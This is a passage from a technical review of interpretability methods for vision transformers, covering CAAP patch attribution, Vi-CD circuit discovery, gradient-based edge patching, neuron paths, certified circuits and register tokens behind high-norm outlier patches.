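By default, CAAP inserts activations from the first layer up to two thirds of the model's depth, which is layer 16 of 24 in a Large ViT. Izadi and colleagues chose this range partly from attention patterns. In the early layers, patches on an object increasingly attend to other patches on the same object. This preference peaks around the middle layers, after which the patches attend more to the background.

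The researchers also tried the cutoff at each layer and found that the maps were best at intermediate cutoffs in all four models. They suggest that early activations contain little evidence about the class, while late ones contain too much information from the rest of the image.

Inserting a single token gave the worst results of the four shapes tested, which is why CAAP inserts a 3×3 block. Each patch's score therefore reflects nine tokens, and two adjacent patches share six of them, so the map can't cleanly separate a patch from its neighbours.

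The researchers tested these settings on the same 500 ImageNet images they used to compare CAAP with other methods, which probably favours CAAP slightly. But they used the same settings for every model, and the results were similar for smaller and larger versions.

### Where CAAP wins and where it doesn't

The deletion metric replaces an image's pixels in order, starting with those the map scores highest, and tracks the class score. A good map makes the class score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion metric starts from a blurred image and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

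The table shows the ImageNet results from the March 2026 version of the paper. "Best other" is the best score among nine earlier methods on each measure.

| | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, CAAP | 42.7 | 34.4 | 43.1 | 31.6 |
| Deletion, best other | 48.6 | 44.3 | 49.2 | 31.8 |
| Insertion, CAAP | 73.4 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 64.8 |
| Insertion, best other | 71.4 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 69.5 |
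| Insertion minus deletion, CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Insertion minus deletion, best other | 22.8 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 35.8 |
| Pointing game, CAAP | 73.4% | 74.2% | 41.4% | 82.8% |
| Pointing game, best other | 53.1% | 56.3% | 45.3% | 70.3% |

The strongest competitors were usually ViT-CX, which masks patch embeddings, and Libra IxG+, which uses corrected gradients. CAAP's lead comes mostly from its deletion scores, which is surprising for a method that works by insertion. On DeiT3-L, Libra IxG+ clearly beat CAAP on insertion and on the combined score. It was also slightly ahead on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, with a combined score of 20.7 against CAAP's 20.3. On Food-101, ViT-CX did slightly better on deletion, but CAAP had the best combined score.

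The pointing game percentages are all consistent with a sample of 128 images, which would give standard errors of about four points. CAAP may therefore have trailed on DINOv2-L by chance, but its 20-point lead on ViT-L/16 is hard to explain that way.

CAAP's rationale is that a patch's activations contain evidence that its pixels alone can't recreate, so the most relevant baseline pastes the pixels of the same 3 × 3 block into a blank image. The paper's combined scores for this baseline don't equal the difference between the insertion and deletion scores it reports. Subtracting them gives 13.9 for ViT-L/16, 31.5 for CLIP-L/14, 29.6 for DINOv2-L/14 and 31.2 for DeiT3-L/16. With these recalculated scores, CAAP still scores higher in all four models, but its lead on DeiT3-L shrinks from 11 points to two. On DINOv2-L, pasting pixels did better than CAAP in the pointing game (52.3% against 41.4%).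 How much the context in the activations helps therefore seems to vary by model, from very little to a lot.

The metrics depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Picard and colleagues tested attribution methods on a ViT with nine different fills. The deletion ranking changed substantially between fills, and the insertion ranking changed slightly. They show that this can happen even in a linear model. If the fill is zero, the best order for removing pixels depends on each pixel's value times its weight, but if the fill adds random noise, it depends only on the weights. In a ResNet-50, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the model normally receives. Subtracting deletion from insertion did not make the rankings stable.

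Izadi and colleagues varied the blank image inside CAAP, but apparently not the fills used in the metrics. *Learn to Rank* (2026), another attribution study on ViTs, averages its metrics over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills, which makes the scores depend less on any one fill. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that deletion, insertion and a related metric all poorly predict how useful attribution methods are in practice.

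### When two patches matter only together

Insertion and removal can give opposite answers about the same patch. Write $f(S)$ for the class logit when the model has evidence only from the patches in $S$, and $N$ for the set of all patches. The two effects of patch $i$ are

$$I_i=f(\{i\})-f(\varnothing),\qquad R_i=f(N)-f(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

CAAP doesn't subtract the blank image's score $f(\varnothing)$, but this is the same for every patch and leaves their order unchanged.

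Suppose the ear and muzzle from the earlier example are the only patches that matter for "Border collie", and the logit is 10 with both present and 0 with neither. The insertion map is empty in the joint case, where the model needs both patches, and the removal map is empty in the redundant case, where either patch is enough.

| | Inserting the ear | Removing the ear |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches needed | 0 | 10 |
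| Either patch enough | 10 | 0 |
| Each patch adds 5 | 5 | 5 |

With two patches, the difference between the two effects is exactly their interaction:

$$R_1-I_1=f(\{1,2\})-f(\{1\})-f(\{2\})+f(\varnothing).$$

A positive difference means the patches work jointly, and a negative one means they are redundant, so computing both maps is more informative than computing one. With many patches, the difference combines a patch's interactions with all the others, and positive and negative interactions can cancel.

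The example uses logits because probabilities can make patches appear to interact when they don't. Suppose two patches each add 5 to a logit that starts at −6, and a sigmoid converts the logit to a probability. Inserting one patch raises the probability from about 0.00 to 0.27, while removing one when both are present lowers it from 0.98 to 0.27. The patches appear to interact, although their effects on the logit add up. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where the logit starts. Izadi and colleagues write CAAP's class score as a probability, so this could affect their maps too.

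Real models show both jointness and redundancy. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced a search for minimal sets of image regions that are enough for a confident prediction. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied this search to 5,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 49 squares. A set was enough if the model kept at least 90% of the full image's class probability when everything outside the set was blurred.

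For DeiT-Small (DeiT-S), the search found an average of nine such sets per image, each with about eight squares. The model can thus reach its answer from several different sets, but each set needs many squares. Eight squares cover about 32 of DeiT-S's own patches, far more than the nine patches that CAAP inserts. The sets may overlap, so finding nine of them doesn't mean that every patch is replaceable.

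The squares in a set also don't behave like a strict "and". Jiang and colleagues removed squares from the sets and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half of the full image's probability. They found about 2,400 per image for DeiT-S and about 300 for ResNet-50. The ViT's confidence apparently tends to decline gradually as parts disappear, so most patches probably lie between the extremes in the example.

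### The blank image as a context

Izadi and colleagues tried black, white, mean-coloured, noisy and blurred noisy images as the blank context, and their deletion and insertion results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but none of these images contains objects. They also may not be neutral for the model, since Picard and colleagues found that models confidently predicted a class for most of the supposedly empty fills they tested.

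An empty context also changes how much attention a patch receives. In a simplified case with one inserted token, CLS gives that token the attention weight

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+Z_0},$$

where $s$ is the match between CLS's query and the token's key, and $Z_0$ is the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all other tokens. Suppose $e^s=4$. If the blank tokens add up to 4, the inserted token gets half the attention. If the other tokens in the real image add up to 36, it gets a tenth. CAAP could therefore give a high score to a patch that CLS barely reads in the actual image, because nothing in the blank image competes with it.

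### What an inserted token already contains

By layer 16, a patch token has passed through many layers where it could take in information from other patches. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patched activation already reflects the clean versions of everything before it. This can matter a lot, as in Huang and Chang's counting model, where the token of an unchanged square could alter the count.

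In the joint case above, the map can look very different depending on where in the network the model combines the two regions. If the ear's token already carries information from the muzzle by the layer where CAAP takes its activations, inserting the ear alone may produce a high score. Inserting a grass patch whose token carries information from both may do the same. If the model combines the two only in CLS, the ear and muzzle patches still score near zero, unless they are close enough to fall into the same block.

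Izadi and colleagues want the score to include this context because they aim to measure the evidence in a patch's representation as the model uses it. As with direct contributions, a high score is therefore evidence about the tokens at that position, not the pixels there.

A test of this could hide patch $i$ in the source image, run the model again and insert the new tokens from the same block. If the score stayed high, most of the evidence must have come from elsewhere. Izadi and colleagues don't report such a test. Their localisation results suggest the highest-scoring tokens usually lie on the object, but patches on the same object may still have copied evidence from one another.

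### Two meanings of a patch's effect

Insertion measures a patch's causal effect by how far its representation moves the model towards a class when almost everything else is blank. Removal measures it by how much the prediction's score drops when the patch is taken out and everything else stays. Both are special cases of $f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)$, where $S$ is empty for insertion and contains all the other patches for removal. Insertion is needed to show that a patch was enough for the prediction, and removal to show that it was necessary.

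The effect of removing a patch also depends on the layer where the removal starts. Replacing the patch's token from the first layer onwards and recomputing all the others removes nearly everything that came from its pixels. Replacing it only from layer 16 onwards leaves the information that other tokens have already copied from it, so a patch that supplied crucial evidence can look unimportant.

The two scores together can still miss a patch that matters. Suppose the logit is 10 whenever at least two of the ear, the muzzle and an eye are present, and 0 otherwise. Inserting any one of them gives 0, and removing any one leaves the other two, so the logit stays at 10. All three patches therefore score zero on both measures. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP does not fully capture such interactions. Detecting them requires inserting or removing several patches at once.

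## Finding the connections a class decision needs

A patch score shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not which heads and MLPs carry it to the classifier. Żukowska and colleagues searched for those routes with Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), which adapts ACDC's edge pruning to ViTs. Earlier circuit methods for vision models mostly selected neurons, channels or features. They identified the parts that matter for a class such as "zebra", but not which parts feed into which others.

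### 2,041 possible edges

In Vi-CD's graph, the embedded image, the heads and the MLPs are senders, because each adds to the residual stream. The attention blocks, the MLPs and the final logits are receivers. Each of the 12 heads in an attention block has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values, but Żukowska and colleagues merge all 36 into a single input node per block.

We can then count ViT-B/16's edges by receiver. The attention block in layer $\ell$ (counting from 1) can receive from the embedded image and from the 12 heads and one MLP of every earlier layer. The MLP in layer $\ell$ can also receive from the 12 heads of its own layer. The logits can receive from all 157 senders. The total is

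$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\big[1+13(\ell-1)\big]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}13\,\ell+157=870+1014+157=2041.$$

Without the merging, the first term would be 36 times as large and the total would be 32,491. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total for GPT-2 Small, a language model that also has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

Merging makes the graph 16 times smaller but loses information. The merged graph can include an edge into the seventh attention block without showing whether it affects where the heads attend or what they copy, or whether it matters to one head or to all 12.

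### Taking the zebra out

Vi-CD needs a corrupted image to pair with each clean one. Żukowska and colleagues took their inpainted images from ForAug, a dataset built from ImageNet photographs. For each class, they used 128 images that the model classified correctly.

Let $x$ be the clean image, $\tilde x$ the image without its object, and $r_u$ what sender $u$ writes into the residual stream. Receiver $v$ then gets the input

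$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u\to v}\big[i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. For example, the ninth MLP might receive one head's output from the run with the zebra and everything else from the run without it. The notation suggests that $r_u(x)$ is a stored value, but the model has to recompute it from $u$'s own partly corrupted inputs. Otherwise, the output would depend only on the edges that lead directly into the logits.

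The search begins with every edge intact. It switches one edge at a time to its corrupted value and measures how far the target class's score falls. If the drop is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted while the remaining edges are tested. The researchers set the threshold separately for each class, aiming to keep over 80% of performance with as few edges as possible. Testing 2,041 edges on 128 images takes about 261,000 single-image forward passes per circuit.

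In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, classified images of the target class almost perfectly. The method also found very sparse circuits in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

This accuracy is measured only on images of the target class, so a circuit that predicted "zebra" for every image would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the result on images of both. They report that the merged circuits could distinguish the classes without further training, which would not have been possible if each circuit always predicted its own class.

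### Why the gradient shortcut did worse

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the gradient method with which Syed and colleagues scored every edge at once. For the edge from $u$ to $v$, its estimate of the effect on the metric $M$ is

$$s_{u\to v}=\big(r_u(\tilde x)-r_u(x)\big)\cdot\nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v}M(x).$$

EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) replaces the gradient at $x$ with an average over several points between $x$ and $\tilde x$. This helps when an effect has saturated. Suppose the class score rises by 1 as a stripe signal $z$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the zebra raises $z$ from 0 to 3. Removing the signal lowers the class score by 1, but the slope at $z=3$ is zero, so EAP estimates the edge's effect as 0. The average slope at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 is one third, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct effect of −1.

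On ViT-B, EAP did little better than deleting edges at random. EAP-IG was clearly better, but it needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for comparable accuracy. Using ten interpolation steps instead of three made little difference.

This may be partly because both gradient methods score each edge separately and then keep the highest-scoring edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that edges chosen this way may not connect into a working route. In their language models with over 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

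However, ACDC doesn't always outperform EAP-IG. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size for identifying who receives an object in a sentence. EAP-IG circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 Small for 98.1% of new prompts on average, and ACDC circuits for 94.7%. Inaccurate gradients may also contribute to EAP's weaker results in ViTs. Correcting the gradients greatly improved the faithfulness of the Yonsei researchers' feature circuits, and the EAP baselines compared with Vi-CD appear to use ordinary gradients. A corrected version of EAP-IG might close some of the gap with far less computation than Vi-CD.

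### One neuron per layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for neuron paths, which are much smaller than edge circuits. A neuron path contains one hidden MLP neuron from each layer, so a path through ViT-B/16 has 12 neurons. They argue that scoring neurons individually can select most of them from a few layers. When they tried individual scoring on two models with nearly the same architecture, both fine-tuned on ImageNet, the important neurons had almost opposite distributions over the layers. One model had been pre-trained with labels and the other by reconstructing hidden patches.

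Their method scores neurons jointly. It scales all the selected neurons from zero up to their actual activations $\bar w_n$ and adds up the gradients of the correct class's probability $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{JAS}=\sum_{n}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha.$$

Starting in the first layer, the algorithm adds whichever neuron gives the highest score together with those it has already chosen.

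The joint attribution score (JAS) is useful for ranking, but it doesn't measure how much the neurons change the probability, because its formula multiplies each activation by the gradients of all the selected neurons instead of only its own. The average score in ViT-L/32 was 1.0086, which is larger than the maximum possible change in a probability, 1.

The interventions are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues set the path's neurons to zero or doubled them and measured the change in accuracy:

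| Change in accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active neurons set to zero | +0.07% | −0.15% | +0.16% | −2.80% |
| Neuron path set to zero | −2.40% | −3.81% | −5.28% | −26.50% |
| Neuron path doubled | +2.04% | +3.06% | +5.02% | +7.28% |

Twelve neurons out of 36,864 have a measurable effect, and choosing them jointly works much better than choosing the most active ones. The gains from doubling are not a practical improvement, because the method uses the correct label to choose the neurons. In the supervised models, most predictions stayed the same without the whole path, so these models can usually reach the answer by other routes.

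Images of the same class often shared neurons at the same layers, and classes with similar meanings had similar paths. The method measures the neurons' joint effect on the output, but it doesn't test whether the neuron in layer 5, for example, influences the one in layer 6, as the word "path" suggests. Wang and colleagues also leave out attention, so their paths can't show how information moves between patches.

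### Related classes share edges

Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between two edge circuits $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard similarity, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped most with those for other dogs, especially Cardigan corgis. The revolver circuit overlapped most with those for rifles and little with those for animals.

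They also searched for circuits that distinguish two given classes. Most edges in these circuits had appeared in the individual circuits of both classes, so a large part of a "zebra circuit" may be used to recognise objects in general. The comparison probably overstates the overlap, because it counts an edge as belonging to a class if the edge appeared in any of that class's repeated runs.

### Suppressing the route for written words

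CLIP sometimes labels an image with a word written on it instead of the object it shows. To find the circuit responsible, Żukowska and colleagues used the image with text as the clean input and the same image without text as the corrupted one, the reverse of the usual roles. The search therefore kept the edges that carry the word's influence.

For each component $j$ in the circuit and each token position $p$, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs with and without text. This gives a direction $v_{j,p}$. At test time, they reduced the part of the component's output $h_p$ that points in this direction:

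$$h_p^{\text{new}}=h_p-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_p\cdot v_{j,p}}{\|v_{j,p}\|^2}\right)v_{j,p}.$$

The ReLU leaves outputs alone if they point the other way, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The results below are averages over 13 words.

| Text on the image | Model names the word | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
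| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers report each result at the strength that cut the attack's success by about 90%, so the drop in accuracy is more informative. Accuracy fell by just over one point for words on the image itself and by about seven points for words along the border.

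The main control applied the same procedure to an equal number of random edges, which reduced the attack's success by much less, and less consistently. With random edges from outside the circuit, the attack's success fell only once the model's general performance was collapsing, and strong interventions up to the middle layers sometimes made the attack more successful. This is good evidence that the search found components that matter for reading text.

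The evidence for the individual connections is weaker because the formula changes what a component sends, and the change may reach all of its receivers, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit than when they kept only the connections their search had selected. Żukowska and colleagues also appear to have tested each circuit on the word they used to find it, which leaves open whether it would protect against other words.

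In a second application, they used the circuits for three weapon classes to stop CLIP from matching harmless images with captions that mention danger. The error rate fell from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%. Using random edges instead lowered it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

### Redundancy or instability

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with different sets of 128 images, the resulting circuits had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges each would share 150 edges at a similarity of 0.6 and about 178 at 0.8. Two random sets of that size would share about 20, so much of the circuit is repeatable. But up to a quarter of its edges might be missing from a circuit found with different images.

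The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the model. Suppose two heads write the same stripe signal, and a later MLP needs only one copy. When Vi-CD tests the first head's edge, the second head still supplies the signal, so the search deletes the edge. It then keeps the second head's edge because the MLP has no other source of the signal. Changing a few of the images could lead the search to keep the first edge and delete the second instead. Either circuit would work, but each would omit one of the two connections that carry the signal in the intact model.

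The disagreement may simply reflect a noisy procedure. Similarity rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128, as one would expect if part of the disagreement were sampling error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that even the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 Small varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its average. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Circuits from resampled data had an average similarity of 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and most of Vi-CD's results would fall below that. Their resampling procedure was different, though, so the comparison is only rough.

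Better estimates may reduce the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes CEAP, a method whose circuits were at least as stable as those of EAP-IG and about equally faithful. It also reports that different sentence templates for one task activate different circuits. Photographs of a zebra's head and of a distant herd might also activate different circuits, in which case neither redundancy nor noise would fully explain the differences.

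A direct test for redundancy is whether different circuits can replace one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 circuits from five language models. Every circuit copied a word from earlier in the text, but the words ranged from rare to common. Although the circuits looked specialised for word frequency, edges found only with rare words also helped copy common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test did detect real differences in small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

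This makes redundancy a plausible explanation for Vi-CD too, though the evidence is weaker. Żukowska and colleagues found that 34.5% of edges recurred in 90–100% of a class's runs, apparently counting only edges that appeared at least once. They don't report how well these recurring edges work alone. Edges that start at attention heads were the least reliable, and most appeared in fewer than half the runs. Since only heads move information between tokens, the circuits are least reliable for the step that combines the patches.

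### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani and colleagues respond to instability by leaving out whatever is unstable. Their procedure can be added to any method for finding circuits:

1. Take the images of one class and delete each with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Find a circuit using the images that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Keep a component only if a statistical test confirms that it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of all such circuits.

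They prove that the decision about every certified component would stay the same after any $r$ changes to the original set of images, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image. For the vision models, they used $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, so

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{\log 0.55}{\log 0.6}\right\rfloor=1.$$

With 50 images per class, the guarantee covers a change to one image, with 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 images, guarantees for the convolutional network ResNet-101 covered up to 59 changes without loss of accuracy.

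In ResNet-101, certified circuits used 34% of the components and correctly classified 95% of the images from their own class, while ordinary circuits used 70% of the components and classified 83% correctly. In ViT-B/16, the peak accuracies of the two kinds of circuit differed by only about two percentage points. For the ViT experiments, Anani and colleagues selected the MLPs' output channels rather than edges. They certified edges only in GPT-2 Small, so their method has not yet shown which of Vi-CD's edges are stable.

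Their results also show that accuracy on a single class can be misleading. The full ResNet-101 correctly classified only 7% of the images in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, but the certified circuits scored 94%. The circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, which Anani and colleagues describe as showing objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The circuits can't have recognised a class that wasn't in the picture, so removing the channels that other classes depend on probably biases the network towards the remaining class.

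Certification also doesn't show whether a component is relevant for the right reason. If every photograph of a boat contains water, a water detector would be perfectly stable. With a method like Vi-CD, redundancy can also cause certification to drop edges that matter. If two edges are interchangeable and the search keeps each one about half the time, neither reaches 95%, and certification drops both.

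*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a given circuit holds across a continuous range of inputs or patched values, whereas Anani and colleagues guarantee that the search would return the same components. According to Anani and colleagues, the required verification software has so far limited such proofs to small models and datasets.

### Whether a faithful circuit is the right one

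A stable and faithful circuit may still differ from the computation in the intact model. Geng and colleagues tested a weaker requirement, that the circuit with the better faithfulness score should also reproduce the model's answers better on new inputs. They compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts and compared the resulting output probabilities with the intact model's. On four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new inputs in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

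The researchers blame what they call context distortion. A circuit's components still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals can change how the components behave. To test this explanation, the researchers took 100 persistent cases and restored some of the model's original signals at the same places in both circuits. In 96 cases, this was enough to give the better circuit the better faithfulness score. The restored signals might also have supplied information that the circuits couldn't compute themselves, so the test can help diagnose the problem but isn't a better way to score circuits.

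The misrankings usually made little practical difference. On average, the preferred circuit matched the model's answers only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often than the other circuit in the pair. With 100 test prompts per task, some of these reversals may be noise. Replacing outside signals with zeros was worse, misranking 38% to 44% of pairs. Vi-CD's choice of replacement seems comparatively safe, because its signals come from the same photograph without the object. But Geng and colleagues studied only language models, and they point out that a circuit can match every answer without using the model's mechanism.

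### Backgrounds and patches

The inpainted images also limit what a Vi-CD circuit can reveal. An edge that carries only information about the savannah has nearly the same value with and without the zebra, so the search can delete it with little effect on the model's output. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it directs the search towards the object. But the circuit can then leave out the background even if the model depends heavily on it. Searching with the object left in place and the background replaced would expose such a dependence.

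Background information also remains in the test, because the 90% of edges outside the circuit still carry everything the model computes from the inpainted scene. Vilas and colleagues found that background tokens can often identify the class without the object, so the circuit's 200 edges may be enough only because the other edges still supply information about the background.

Each edge also covers all tokens at once, so the circuit doesn't identify which patches matter. Giving each of ViT-B/16's 197 tokens its own edges would increase the graph to about 371,000 edges, not counting the links between tokens inside each head. It would take less compute to use the segmentation masks to divide the tokens into CLS, object patches and background patches, which would give about 5,800 edges. The circuit would then show whether a head matters for what it writes into CLS or for what it writes into the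 zebra's patches.

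## How patch tokens come to carry information about the whole image

Sorting a circuit's tokens into object and background patches is informative only if each token still represents its own part of the image. In many large ViTs, a token on plain background can lose much of its local content and come to hold information about the whole image. This token entanglement is distinct from polysemanticity in neurons. Researchers have traced such tokens to a few MLP neurons that write very large values into them and, a few layers earlier, to patches that attend unusually strongly to CLS.

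### Tokens ten times the usual length

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated why LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. They measured the norm, or length, of each patch token's output vector. In the giant version of DINOv2, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150. The norms of these outlier tokens were roughly ten times those of the others.

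The outliers began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to be on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what the tokens held, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens:

| Probe | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | CLS |
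|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The outlier tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, and more about the whole image. They were slightly better than ordinary tokens for classifying ImageNet images and far better for telling similar aircraft or cars apart, where a random ordinary token did very poorly.

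Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. To prevent this, they added register tokens to the input. Like CLS, these start as learned vectors with no image content, but the model discards them at the output. In models trained with registers, the registers had the large norms instead of the patch tokens. A probe on a single register identified 71.1% of aircraft, close to the 73.3% for outlier patch tokens in a model without registers.

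With registers added to DINOv2, LOST correctly located an object in 55.4% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Registers also removed OpenCLIP's outliers, but LOST did slightly worse with that model than before. Registers left the ordinary patch tokens much as they were, since a probe found the tokens' positions about equally well in models with registers (65.8%) and without them (66.3%).

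### Large norms and strong attention

Darcet and colleagues treated the tokens with high norms and the tokens that receive unusual attention from CLS as the same tokens. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the study on more models and found that the two groups don't always match. In DINOv2-L, CLS attended strongly to some background patches whose final norms were ordinary. This mismatch may partly depend on where one measures the norm, because the outliers' norms in that model are very high after the second-to-last layer and drop sharply in the last.

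Model size alone doesn't determine whether high-norm outliers appear. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small models such as OpenCLIP-B. In that model, a probe on one of the 2% of tokens with the highest norms identified the ImageNet class in 69.5% of images, compared with 59.2% for other patch tokens. In DINOv2-S, which has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

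The loss of local content is less consistent. Pixel reconstruction was less accurate from high-norm tokens than from others in all four standard ViTs tested. But in OpenCLIP-B, a probe predicted the exact patch position correctly slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from others (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average error was larger for high-norm tokens.

### The neurons behind the large norms

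Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the component that creates the outliers. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the largest patch norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6 (counting from 0), and strong attention from CLS followed. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active at the outlier positions. In DINOv2-L, the jump came at the MLP in layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

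The researchers found these "register neurons" automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over outlier positions in many images and keeping the neurons with the highest averages, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-L. They then took each register neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the attention from CLS moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations.

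The chosen position can also be outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added an empty token to DINOv2-L and moved the activations there, which gave the model a test-time register without retraining. LOST's success on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. A probe on the new token alone reached 84.5%, the same as a probe on the original outliers.

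Moving outliers also provides causal evidence that they suppress local content. When Jiang and colleagues moved CLIP's outliers onto the patches containing a misleading written word, the attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the word in the image (7.6%).

### What later layers need from the outliers

The probes show that outliers hold global information, but not that later layers retrieve it. To test whether OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 needs its outliers, Jiang and colleagues set its register neurons to zero everywhere. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a fixed key and value, taken from a test-time register and averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%.

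This restored something for the heads to attend to, but no information about the particular image. The outliers therefore seem to matter for ImageNet classification mainly as a constant that is the same for every image. They may also supply image-specific evidence, but this test would not detect it if CLS could get the same evidence elsewhere.

Fesser and colleagues found a similar result for attention sinks that write almost the same vector into every token. Replacing such a sink's value vector with one from another image changed the final patch representations much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector. In DINOv2 with registers, most sinks were registers, some of which had very short value vectors while others wrote a shared vector. Adding registers therefore moves this function to them but does not remove it. Together, these results weaken the idea that outliers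 serve as a memory for the image. They are also consistent with Huang and Chang's finding that their counting model did not always use information that could be decoded from it.

### Why reading CLS could make patches alike

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only neurons, and that attention may also help create outliers. An MLP processes one token at a time, so the register neurons must respond to something already present in that token. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) propose that patches pick up global information by repeatedly attending to CLS.

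They illustrate the idea with a simplified transformer that has attention and residual connections but no MLPs, layer normalisation or learned projections. A patch copies the vectors it attends to directly:

$$x_i^{\ell+1}=x_i^\ell+A_{i0}^\ell x_0^\ell+\sum_{j\ge1}A_{ij}^\ell x_j^\ell,\qquad x_0^{\ell+1}=2x_0^\ell.$$

The second equation assumes that CLS reads only itself, so it doubles in length at each layer and never changes direction. Now let $e_i^\ell=x_i^\ell-x_0^\ell$ be the difference between patch $i$ and CLS. Because the attention weights sum to one, subtracting the two equations gives

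$$e_i^{\ell+1}=e_i^\ell+\sum_{j\ge1}A_{ij}^\ell e_j^\ell.$$

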